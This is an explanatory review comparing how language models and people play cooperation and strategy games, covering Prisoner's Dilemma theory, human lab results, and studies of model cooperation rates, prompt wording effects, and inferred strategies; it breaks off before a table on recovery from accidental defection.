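# How language models and people differ in cooperation and strategic reasoning

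## The games, how people play them, and how language models are trained

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it. For decades economists and psychologists have used simple games, played for money, to study when people cooperate and how well they anticipate one another. In the last few years researchers have had language models play the same games, and the models often play differently from people. The games are of four kinds: the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each gain by betraying the other; public goods games, which pose a similar problem to a group; coordination games, in which players do well only if their choices fit together; and guessing games, in which players do well by predicting what others will choose.

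In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 54 participants at a British university each play seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with no chance to exchange messages. In the opening round, the model cooperated 98 to 100% of the time and the participants 50 to 65%, depending on the game. Both sides had the same payoffs and rules, but the participants knew they were playing a machine, and the study had no group in which people played each other without chat. Some of the gap may therefore come from how people treat machines.

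### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Four payoffs define the game, most commonly 5, 3, 1 and 0. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) used these values for the main experiment in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*. Anwar and Georgalos took their payoffs from an earlier study of people.

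| Player's choice | Partner's choice | Player's payoff | Pal and colleagues | Anwar and Georgalos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | Cooperate | T, the temptation | 5 | 37 |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | R, the reward | 3 | 30 |
| Defect | Defect | P, the punishment | 1 | 17 |
| Cooperate | Defect | S, the sucker's payoff | 0 | 0 |

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. Researchers often add the condition 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot score more by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. A player scores more by defecting, whatever the partner does. In the standard version, defecting adds 2 points (T − R) against a cooperator and 1 point (P − S) against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Yet both players would score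 more if both cooperated. Researchers usually measure behavior by the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which a player cooperates.

Repeating a game changes the problem because a partner can respond to a defection in later rounds. Experimenters usually let chance decide the length of the game. After each round, another follows with a fixed continuation probability δ, which the players know. A game lasts five rounds on average when δ = 0.8 and two when δ = 0.5. Some papers, including the one by Pal and colleagues, instead give the stopping probability, 1 − δ.

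How large must δ be for cooperation to make sense for a player who cares only about points? Suppose the partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects for ever. A player who always cooperates against such a partner earns R in every round. Weighting each round by the chance that the game reaches it gives

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A player who defects now earns T once. From then on the partner defects, and the best reply is to defect as well, for P in each round:

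T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good when R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

Waiting a few rounds before defecting does not change the answer, because the player would face the same comparison then. For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. When δ is 0.5, cooperating throughout and defecting at once both yield 6 points on average. For payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0, the threshold is 7/20, or 0.35. Anwar and Georgalos set δ at 0.8, far above that threshold, where steady cooperation yields an average of 150 points and defecting at once yields 105.

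Self-interested players can sustain cooperation when this condition holds, but they may not do so, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium at every value of δ. The condition also leaves out S, the payoff for cooperating while the partner defects, which matters to a player who is unsure of the partner. Under a stricter test, cooperating must be the better choice when the partner is equally likely to defect from the start or to cooperate until the player defects and then defect forever. Game theorists call cooperation that passes this test risk dominant. It requires δ ≥ (T − R + P − S) / (T − S), which gives 0.6 for the standard payoffs and about 0.65 for those of Anwar and Georgalos.

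### Standard strategies

A strategy for the repeated game is a complete rule for what to do after any history. Five simple strategies recur throughout the literature. Two of them, always cooperate and always defect, do not depend on the partner's moves. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Grim trigger, used in the derivation above, cooperates until the partner defects and then defects in every later round. Win-stay lose-shift cooperates in the first round, and afterwards cooperates only if both players made the same choice in the previous round. This means it repeats a choice that brought one of the two higher payoffs and switches after one of the two lower ones.

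All five can be written as memory-one strategies, which consist of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In the table below, 1 means certain cooperation and 0 means certain defection.

| Strategy | First round | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the player defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
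| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Four of these rules produce unbroken cooperation between partners who never defect. They lead to different behavior only after someone defects. After one player in a pair defects once by mistake, two tit-for-tat players take turns retaliating, two grim-trigger players never cooperate again, and two win-stay lose-shift players both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. It is therefore hard to tell from a high cooperation rate alone which rule a player is following.

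### How people play the repeated game

Early experiments found that the continuation probability had only a modest effect on how much people cooperated, because the players were inexperienced. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had 266 New York University students play between 23 and 77 repeated games each, randomly rematching them after every game. They fixed T at 50, P at 25 and S at 12, and varied the reward R and the continuation probability. The cooperation rates below are for the first round of a game.

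| R | Lowest δ at which cooperation is an equilibrium | First game, δ = 0.5 | First game, δ = 0.75 | All games, δ = 0.5 | All games, δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 34% | 34% | 10% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 54% | 37% | 19% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.08 | 57% | 57% | 39% | 85% |

The chance of further rounds had no visible effect on how the students played their first game, but it had a large effect over the whole session. First-round cooperation fell from 29% early in the session to about 5% late in the session where cooperation could not be an equilibrium (R = 32, δ = 0.5), and rose from 47% to 71% where cooperation was risk dominant. It also drifted down in the games where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, so the threshold derived above is a poor guide to what people do just beyond it. Once the students' play had stabilized, always defect and tit-for-tat together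 accounted for about 80% of it.

The pattern appears in data from more than one laboratory. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled the raw data of 2,415 participants from 15 papers. Their estimates imply that raising δ from about 0.1 to about 0.9 increases first-round cooperation by about 14 percentage points in a person's first game, 39 points in the seventh and 61 points in the fifteenth. Much of the data comes from their own experiments, but they report that the main results hold when those are excluded.

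Comparisons between language models and people should account for people's experience with the game. Anwar and Georgalos, for instance, reset the model before every game, while their participants carried what they had learned from one game to the next. Whether a model looks more or less sensitive to the future than people can depend on whether those people are beginners or on their fifteenth game.

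When both players know which round is the last, a self-interested player defects in it because no later round follows. Both players can foresee this, so cooperating in the round before gains them nothing either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they defect from the first round on. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction.

People do not play that way, at least not at first. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) had students play 20 or 30 games with a fixed, announced length of four or eight rounds and either a strong or a weak temptation to defect. In the later games of the session, 51.6% cooperated in the first round and only 3.6% in the last. First-round cooperation ranged from 19.5% in the short game with strong temptation to 88.2% in the long game with weak temptation, where just 3.0% still cooperated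 in the last round.

Most participants came to use what Embrey and colleagues call threshold strategies, in which a player cooperates as long as the partner does, up to some chosen round, and defects from then on. The best reply to a partner who will defect from round five is to defect from round four, so cooperation unravelled from the end. The unravelling was slow, and after thirty games of the easiest version it had still not reached the first round. People seem to learn backward induction gradually, from experience, and few apply it in full.

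### Public goods games

A public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each member receives an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all members, including those who gave nothing. In the version that Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, used, four people each hold 20 tokens, and member i, who contributes gᵢ, earns

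20 − gᵢ + 0.4 × (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄).

The 0.4 is the marginal per-capita return, which is the pool's multiplier (1.6) divided by the number of members. A member who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets 0.4 back, while the group as a whole receives 1.6. If all four contribute everything, each earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the pool pays each member 0.4 × 60 = 24, so the contributors end with 24 and the free rider, who also kept 20, ends with 44. As long as the return is below 1, a self-interested member does best by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. Full contribution is still best for the group if the return is above one divided by the number of members.

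Fischbacher and Gächter wanted to know why contributions in such games nearly always shrink over time. They asked 140 students in Zurich to fill in a table with how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three players, from 0 to 20 tokens, and paid them according to their answers. Of the students, 55% were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Another 23% gave nothing regardless of what others gave, 12% gave more as others did up to a point and then gave less, and 10% followed no clear pattern.

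The same students also played ten rounds in groups that changed every time, so nobody could build a relationship with particular partners. Contributions began at around 8 tokens and fell in all six sessions, by roughly 0.6 tokens a round.

Contributions can fall towards zero even when most members of a group would like to cooperate. Free riders aren't necessary for this, because most conditional cooperators match others only in part. On average, a participant who expected the others to give x tokens was willing to give about 1 + 0.4x. Someone who expected 8 tokens would therefore give a little over 4, and if everyone then expected that amount from the others, they would give less than 3 in the next round. In practice, expectations adjust and contributions decline more slowly than this. In Fischbacher and Gächter's simulations, contributions stayed level when players matched their expectations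 exactly, but fell when every player had the same partial willingness to match, even with no free riders.

### How language models are trained

A base model is a network that has completed only the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. It continues whatever text it receives. Given the rules of a game, it may name a move, but it has not yet been trained to follow instructions or help a user.

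Post-training covers everything after that. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate demonstrations of good answers. They then optimise it for preferences or rewards, using various methods. Direct preference optimisation trains the model on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers that a separate model, fitted to human judgements, scores highly. Group relative policy optimisation compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Some developers release a version of their model from each stage, which lets researchers see what each stage changes. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses seven such model families to study cooperation.

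Chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Liu and colleagues had each model write a rationale and then pick an action, whereas Pal and colleagues told theirs to output a single letter with no explanation. A model given the second instruction may still work through the problem in text that the experimenter does not see.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to produce a long chain of thought before answering, mostly through rewards for correct solutions to problems whose answers a computer can check. Users can often set how much reasoning the model does; Anwar and Georgalos ran GPT-5.2 at medium effort. A reasoning trace is the recorded chain of thought, or the shorter rationale that accompanies a decision.

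### Five kinds of difference

Studies most often report the average level of cooperation, which can differ between models and people. But even when the averages match, the two can differ in what they do after a partner defects and whether they ever resume cooperation. They can also respond differently to incentives, such as a larger temptation to defect, a smaller chance of another round, or an announced end to the game.

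People and models can also differ in how much behavior varies from player to player. A 50% cooperation rate can mean that half the players always cooperate and half always defect, or that every player cooperates half the time. People vary a good deal, as the mixture of types in Zurich shows. Repeated runs of one model may not vary in the same way, and in self-play, where every player is a copy of the same model, a group may lack that mixture. Finally, the stated reasons for a choice can differ. Economists usually infer people's motives from their decisions. A language model can write a rationale for every move, but the rationale is useful evidence only to the extent that it is related to the choice.

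Under the training explanation, such differences come from tendencies the model learned from text, demonstrations and rewards before any game began. Under the inference-time explanation, they come from the reasoning the model does, or leaves out, when it makes a choice.

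## How often models cooperate compared with people

### The early finding

Most studies of the first widely used chat models found them at least as cooperative as people in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) tested Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in games of 100 rounds. Each model played against a program that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. The researchers tried probabilities from 0 to 1 and ran each version of the game 100 times. The prompt told the model to get as many points as it could in the long run.

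Fontana and colleagues also checked that the models understood the game by asking them during play about the rules, earlier moves and running totals. The models answered most kinds of question with 80 to 100% accuracy, but the researchers first had to put the totals in the prompt because Llama 2 was bad at adding them up. Pal and colleagues, reviewing this work, note that when Llama 2 could see every past round, it started cooperating after round 50 with a program that always defected. A high cooperation rate can therefore mean that a model has lost track of the game. Fontana and colleagues used the games against this program to decide how many recent rounds to show.

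None of the three models tended to defect first. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do, and they seldom retaliated as long as the program defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3 rarely cooperated unless the program always did, which Fontana and colleagues considered closer to human behavior.

Fontana and colleagues recruited no participants, so they compared the models with people indirectly, using published experiments, such as those of Dal Bó and Fréchette, in which people played each other. Against a program that moves at random, defecting earns more in every round and cooperating brings no later reward, because the program ignores its partner's moves. Llama 3, the least cooperative of the three models, therefore played the game best.

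*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study in which Mei and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people. In most games, GPT-4's choices could pass for a person's. It cooperated more than the median person in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it was more generous than people usually are in a trust game, where one player sends money that the other may or may not return. People's choices were more varied and more extreme than GPT-4's.

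In October 2026, the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues still described language models as "surprisingly cooperative". It based this largely on Fontana and colleagues' paper and another early study, but added that newer reasoning models complicate this conclusion.

### From 1.5% to 71.5%

Results from newer models do not fit any general statement about whether models cooperate more or less than people. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of the games were cooperation problems, including four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and three public goods games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated how many. Affonso labelled the options with random letters and shuffled their order, so that a model's bias toward one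 letter or the first option would not distort its cooperation rate.

Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the rates for three developers.

| Developer | Model | Cooperation rate | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 (two versions) | 39–40% | Models and scripted players |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet and Opus (four models) | 69–72% | Scripted players only |
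| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | Models and scripted players |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | Models and scripted players |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | Models and scripted players |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | Models and scripted players |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | Scripted players only |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | Models and scripted players |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | Models and scripted players |
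| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | Models and scripted players |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | Scripted players only |

The same models behaved much more alike in other kinds of game. Affonso compared them using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the models' scores divided by the mean. It was 0.06 for success in coordination games and 0.11 for a score of how many steps ahead a model reasons. An index of competitiveness, based on auctions and similar contests, ranged only from 0.28 to 0.38. But trust varied almost as widely as cooperation, from 0.03 to 0.66 on Affonso's index. The models seem to have similar strategic skills but differ widely in how inclined they are to cooperate.

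Affonso reports that people cooperate about 37% of the time on average in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas and contribute an average of 37.7% of their endowment in public goods games. The larger Claude models and the Gemini 3 models cooperate more than people do, while the small GPT-5 models cooperate far less.

Some of these comparisons are less reliable than others because the models did not all face the same opponents. Sixteen models, most of them small, played each other, copies of themselves and scripted players such as tit-for-tat, five times in each combination. Nine larger models played only scripted players, once in each combination. A model that returns cooperation for cooperation will cooperate more often against friendlier opponents, so this difference may explain part of the 30-point gap between the Haiku models and the larger Claudes, and part of GPT-5.4's lead over smaller models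 in the same family. It does not affect the fall in OpenAI's small models from 50.3% to 1.5% or the rise in Google's Flash models from 8.3% to 56.8%, because all of those models played the same set of games.

The human figure of 37% is also hard to compare with the models' rates, because it comes from one-round games and the models mostly played ten rounds. Developers have released newer models since Affonso's paper appeared in April 2026. Cooperation rates have shifted so much between versions that a new model may not cooperate at the same rate as the one it replaces.

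### The choice of human baseline

Dal Bó and Fréchette found that people's cooperation rate also depends on the reward and the chance of another round. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small models with data from a 2022 experiment in which people played 100 rounds. The people cooperated 56.1% of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5% when the partner changed every round.

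Most of the models did not make this distinction between fixed and changing partners. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Google's Gemma cooperated 93% of the time with a fixed partner and 88% with changing ones. Microsoft's Phi shifted in the opposite direction from people, cooperating 28% of the time with a fixed partner and 50% with changing ones. Averaged over the two conditions, Phi cooperated 39% of the time and people 42%, so Phi looks like a good match for people if only the averages are compared.

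This is weak evidence about any one model. Gao and Raffo ran one 100-round game per model in each condition, and they told the model in the prompt that it was a human with a limited ability to work out the best strategy. The prompt also always listed the cooperative action first, so Qwen's perfect cooperation record could reflect a tendency to pick the first option.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) reports a larger test, in which twelve open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) played ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of themselves. The human benchmark was the range of average cooperation rates across published experiments, 20% to 50%. No model fell within that range. Ten cooperated between 73% and 100% of the time, and the other two 0% and 7%. A learning rule that economists proposed in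 1995, which repeats actions in proportion to their past payoffs, cooperated in 42% of rounds, within the human range.

The twelve models were small, and only one was a reasoning model, so these results do not carry over to the leading models of 2026. They show that the early finding holds for many small chat models, with clear exceptions. Two Qwen models of about the same size, but from different generations, cooperated 7% and 100% of the time.

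### What an average hides

Repeated runs of one model vary much less than a group of people. The standard deviation of the cooperation rate across 30 runs rounded to 0.00 for six of the twelve models Bin Tareaf tested, and was below 0.10 for ten. The standard deviation between the models' average rates was 0.36.

A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose each player has a personal probability p of cooperating, and that every round is an independent draw. If researchers measure each player's cooperation rate over n rounds, the variance of those rates is

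Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)] / n.

The first term comes from differences between players, and the second from chance within each player's game. If half the players in a group always cooperate and half always defect, the first term is 0.25 and the second is zero, so the standard deviation is 0.5. If the group instead consists of copies of one model that cooperates with probability 0.5 in each of ten rounds, the first term is zero and the second is 0.25/10, or 0.025, so the standard deviation is about 0.16. Both groups cooperate half the time on average, but in the first some pairs never defect and some never cooperate, while in the second nearly every pair both cooperates and defects.

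More runs do not fix this because each model effectively acts as a single subject, as Cera Palatsi and colleagues put it. Running a model a thousand times measures its cooperation rate more precisely, but it is more like asking one person a thousand times than surveying a thousand people. The problem is worse when researchers turn down the randomness of the output, since 50 identical answers may then give them little more information than one.

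In 2023, in one of the earliest studies of this kind, Horton had a version of GPT-3 play games in which one player decides how much money each of two people receives (summarised by Cera Palatsi and colleagues). With no instructions about what to value, the model always chose the option with the largest total for the two players, and it gave the same answer each time Horton repeated a question. People's choices varied more, and to reproduce them Horton had to combine copies of the model with different instructions: 52% were told to be selfish, 32% to care about the total, and 15% to dislike inequality.

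Without instructions, the model behaved like about a third of the population that Horton needed. It could behave like the rest when told to, but Horton chose the proportions by matching human data, so a researcher without such data would not have known which proportions to use.

### A close match with people

Cera Palatsi and colleagues also ran their own experiment, which is the best evidence here that a single model can reproduce human cooperation without assigned personalities. Their human data came from an earlier study of more than 500 visitors, averaging 31 years old, to a games festival in Barcelona in 2014. The visitors played one-round, two-player games against random opponents and won lottery tickets according to their points.

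All the games had the same reward for mutual cooperation (R = 10) and the same payoff for mutual defection (P = 5). The temptation T ranged from 5 to 15, and the payoff S for cooperating with a defector ranged from 0 to 10, which gives 121 games. The 25 games with T above 10 and S below 5 are strict Prisoner's Dilemmas. In other games, cooperating is the better choice, or the best choice depends on what the other player does.

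Three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, played every game 20 times. The table compares them with the visitors and with the Nash equilibrium. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of cooperation rates being compared rise and fall together perfectly from game to game. The typical gap is the square root of the average squared difference in cooperation rates.

| Player | Average cooperation | Correlation with people | Typical gap from people | Correlation with Nash equilibrium |
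|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | – | – | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 0.89 | 18 points | 0.77 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57% | 0.79 | 25 points | 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 0.70 | 30 points | 0.60 |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 0.78 | 31 points | – |

Llama's choices were closer to the human visitors' than the equilibrium predictions were, though it cooperated somewhat less than the visitors, contrary to the usual finding. Like them, it cooperated often when the payoff for cooperating while the other player defects (S) was at least as large as the payoff for defecting while the other cooperates (T), and rarely when T exceeded the payoff for mutual cooperation (R). Qwen followed the equilibrium. Mistral cooperated mainly when T was no larger than R, as would be best if the other player were certain to cooperate.

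The match is between average cooperation rates across games. The Barcelona researchers had sorted the visitors into types: 20% optimists, who cooperate when R exceeds T; 21% pessimists, who cooperate when S exceeds P; 30% envious players, who cooperate only when they cannot end up behind; 17% who always cooperate; and 12% with no clear rule. In a strict Prisoner's Dilemma, these rules imply a cooperation rate of about 23%, from the 17% who always cooperate and half of the 12% with no clear rule. A single model can reach a similar rate without containing any such types, and Cera Palatsi and colleagues say they aimed to match the population rather than individuals.

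The researchers matched the human results only after changing the prompts and filtering the answers. When they asked Llama for a one-word answer, its cooperation looked almost random. They rewrote the original instructions, replacing the lottery tickets with ten euros a point and stating that the difference between the two players' points did not affect the prize. They then had the models reason in steps, and used Qwen to remove answers that contained errors of logic or arithmetic. For some games, the filter rejected so many answers that they had to accept up to a quarter of the answers unfiltered.

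The researchers chose the versions of the step-by-step prompt and the filter that produced the most cooperation in games where S is at least as large as T. Cooperating is the only sensible choice in those games, and people also cooperate most in them, so the tuning partly explains why the model matches people there. But these are only 21 of the 121 games, and tuning on them would not by itself produce the right pattern in the rest.

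Llama also played 320 games that people had not, with payoffs outside the original grid. Its choices in those games are the predictions the paper's title refers to. Cera Palatsi and colleagues preregistered a human experiment to test them but had not yet run it. So far, the evidence is that one of three models, with a carefully built procedure, fits one set of human data well.

Llama 3.1 8B was slightly less cooperative than people in these one-shot games, but it cooperated 94% of the time in Bin Tareaf's repeated games. Qwen 2.5 7B, which stayed close to the Nash equilibrium in the one-shot games, cooperated in every round of the repeated ones. One-shot games give less reason to cooperate, and Cera Palatsi and colleagues also made their models reason at length before choosing. Either difference in setup could account for much of the gap.

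### One added sentence

Pal and colleagues measured the effect of wording by adding a single sentence to an otherwise unchanged prompt. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, asking each question 50 times with settings that make a model's output nearly the same from run to run. Of the nine sentences they tried, four encouraged competition, four encouraged consideration for the other player, and one, "Play like a pro", could be read either way. The table shows how often each model cooperated in the first round.

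| Added sentence | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| "Play like a pro" | 98% | 100% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| "Think about winning" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% | 100% |
| "Maximize your own number of points" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| "Try to get more points than the other agent" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 100% |
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14% | 22% |
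| Any of the four considerate sentences | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

First-round cooperation was already near its maximum, so considerate sentences such as "Be a saint" and "Think about fair outcomes" could hardly raise it, but they had more effect on what the models did after a defection. "Think about winning" took Claude and GPT-4o from full cooperation to none in the first round, and made both models defect every time after a round in which both players had cooperated. It did not affect Llama in either situation.

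A model told to exploit its partner does so, as expected. The effect of the sentence about maximizing points is more informative because that sentence adds so little. The prompt already said that the final reward was the total number of points, but not that the model should try to make that total large. Adding this goal ended first-round cooperation in three of the five models. Without it, those models may have assumed a goal of their own, such as a good result for both players.

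This matters when comparing studies because their prompts differ on this point. Fontana and colleagues told their models to collect as many points as possible, and Gao and Raffo told theirs to do only that. Both still found high cooperation, so the instruction does not stop every model from cooperating. But two studies of Claude Sonnet 4 could correctly report opposite defaults if only one included the instruction.

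Presenting the same information differently can also change how often models cooperate. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order in which the prompt listed the two actions, cooperation fell by 58 percentage points in one Qwen model and by 40 in Llama 3.1. Such large effects were unusual. Across three kinds of game, changes in presentation alone had a statistically significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, compared with 56 of 111 for changes to the content, such as giving the model a selfish personality. Pal and colleagues always used the letter L for cooperation and named it first, which may have raised their starting rates. This choice cannot explain the effect of the added sentences, since the letters and their order stayed the same.

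Llama 3.3 70B cooperated far more often in one study than in another. With Pal and colleagues' original prompt, it cooperated at least 98% of the time after its partner had just cooperated. In Affonso's games, it did so 14% of the time. Both rates cover only moves made after the partner cooperated, so tougher opponents are not an obvious explanation. Affonso pooled several kinds of game, announced the number of rounds, shuffled the labels, allowed more randomness in the output and let the models write before choosing. Any of these could explain the difference.

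A default cooperation rate therefore describes a model together with its prompt, its settings and its opponents. Researchers can still rank models by their rates in the same set of games, and the gap between GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Flash in Affonso's data is too wide to dismiss as noise. To say that a model is more cooperative than people, researchers would need to give people the same instructions, preferably in several wordings. Pal and colleagues gave their nine sentences only to models, so their experiment doesn't show whether people told to think about winning would have changed their behavior as much as Claude did or as little as Llama did.

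## How models respond when a partner defects

When Pal and colleagues paired their five models for games of "at least 10 rounds", every model cooperated in every round, even though GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 follow different rules. After one accidental defection, two copies of GPT-4o would never cooperate again, while two copies of Claude would take turns defecting.

### Inferring a strategy from choices

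In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) looked for the strategies of several small models by recording their moves in real games and estimating how often each model cooperated after each outcome of the previous round. These estimates are limited because some outcomes are rare and the models could see up to 20 earlier moves. Pal and colleagues point out that such estimates summarize behavior across many different histories and may not describe a rule that the model follows.

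Pal and colleagues asked models to choose between L (cooperation) and R (defection) in a prompt that avoided the usual vocabulary of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompt listed the payoffs and stated what each player had chosen and earned in the previous round. The researchers asked each model 50 times about each of the four possible previous outcomes and 50 times about the opening round. The share of L answers in each situation gives one of the five probabilities that make up a memory-one strategy.

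| Model | First round | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the model defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.56 |

With fifty answers, a model that never chose L could still have a true cooperation rate of up to about 0.07, and GPT-5's observed rate of 0.54 is compatible with a true rate from 0.40 to 0.67.

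All five models kept cooperating after mutual cooperation, and all but Llama always defected after a partner had exploited them. They differ mainly in the last two columns. GPT-4o's answers match grim trigger exactly. Claude defected only when it had cooperated and its partner had not. This rule, known as Forgiver, is tit-for-tat except that the player cooperates again after both have defected. GPT-5 falls between Forgiver and win-stay lose-shift, and Gemini follows a noisy win-stay lose-shift. Llama resembles generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes cooperates after a defection.

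The considerate sentences that Pal and colleagues added to their prompt also changed how some models responded to exploitation. With "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit", Claude and GPT-4o went from never cooperating to always cooperating after a partner exploited them. "Be a saint" had the same effect on every model except Llama. Llama had been the only model to cooperate after being exploited, but with this sentence it defected all 50 times.

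### Partners and rivals

Pal and colleagues also asked what these strategies achieve against any possible opponent. They call a strategy a partner if it cooperates fully with a copy of itself and no opponent can earn more against it than the copy does. The second condition makes it a Nash equilibrium. A rival is a strategy that never earns less than its opponent. Always defect is a rival but not a partner. In an endless game, grim trigger is both, because an opponent can exploit it only once, and one round doesn't change the average payoff over infinitely many rounds. Most memory-one strategies are neither.

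In an endless game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, all five models' strategies are partners, and GPT-4o's is also a rival. Claude's strategy only just qualifies as a partner. Against an opponent that always defects, it cooperates in the first round and earns 0 while the opponent earns 5. It defects in the second round, and both earn 1. Because it cooperates again after mutual defection, these two rounds repeat. The opponent averages 3 per round, exactly what it would have earned by cooperating, and Claude's strategy averages 0.5.

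If there is any chance that the game will end, the defector does slightly better than a cooperator because each 5 comes before a 1. With continuation probability δ, its average payoff, weighting each round by the chance of reaching it, is

(1 − δ)(5 + δ + 5δ² + δ³ + …) = (5 + δ) / (1 + δ),

which is greater than 3 whenever δ is below 1. At δ = 0.99, when a game lasts 100 rounds on average, it is 3.01. Claude's strategy is therefore no longer an equilibrium. Those of Gemini and GPT-5 also fail the test at this length, while those of GPT-4o and Llama remain partners.

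### One accidental defection

Being hard to exploit can make it harder to recover from a mistake. Suppose two copies of a strategy, A and B, have been cooperating, and A defects once by accident. The table shows A's move first, with C for cooperation and D for defection.

| Strategy | Accident | 1 round later | 2 rounds later | 3 rounds later | Long-run points per round, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
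| Grim trigger (GPT-4o) | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D | 1 |
| Forgiver (Claude Sonnet 4) | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D | 2.5 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C | 3 |

After an accidental defection, two grim-trigger players never return to cooperation, while two win-stay lose-shift players soon do. The win-stay lose-shift pair loses 5 points in total, 1 in the round of the accident and 4 in the next.

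Under Claude's rule, B defects in reply to A's defection, while A goes back to cooperating. A then defects in reply to B, B cooperates, and the two keep swapping roles. Each earns 5 in one round and 0 in the next.

If accidents are rare but keep happening, two copies of Claude's rule switch between cooperating and alternating. Any accident during cooperation starts the alternation, which lasts until another accident causes both players to make the same move. Both then cooperate, whether that move was cooperation or defection. The pair therefore spends about half its time in each pattern, and each player averages (3 + 2.5) / 2 = 2.75 points. Tit-for-tat can also get stuck in mutual defection, and averages 2.25. Win-stay lose-shift stays close to 3 and grim trigger close to 1.

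None of the five models followed pure win-stay lose-shift, and three of them gave mixed answers in some situations. The table shows how many rounds two copies of each model would take to return to mutual cooperation after an accidental defection, calculated by treating the answer frequencies as probabilities. Pure win-stay lose-shift would take 2 rounds. The table also includes results from a second version of the experiment, in which Pal and colleagues put the last two rounds in the prompt.

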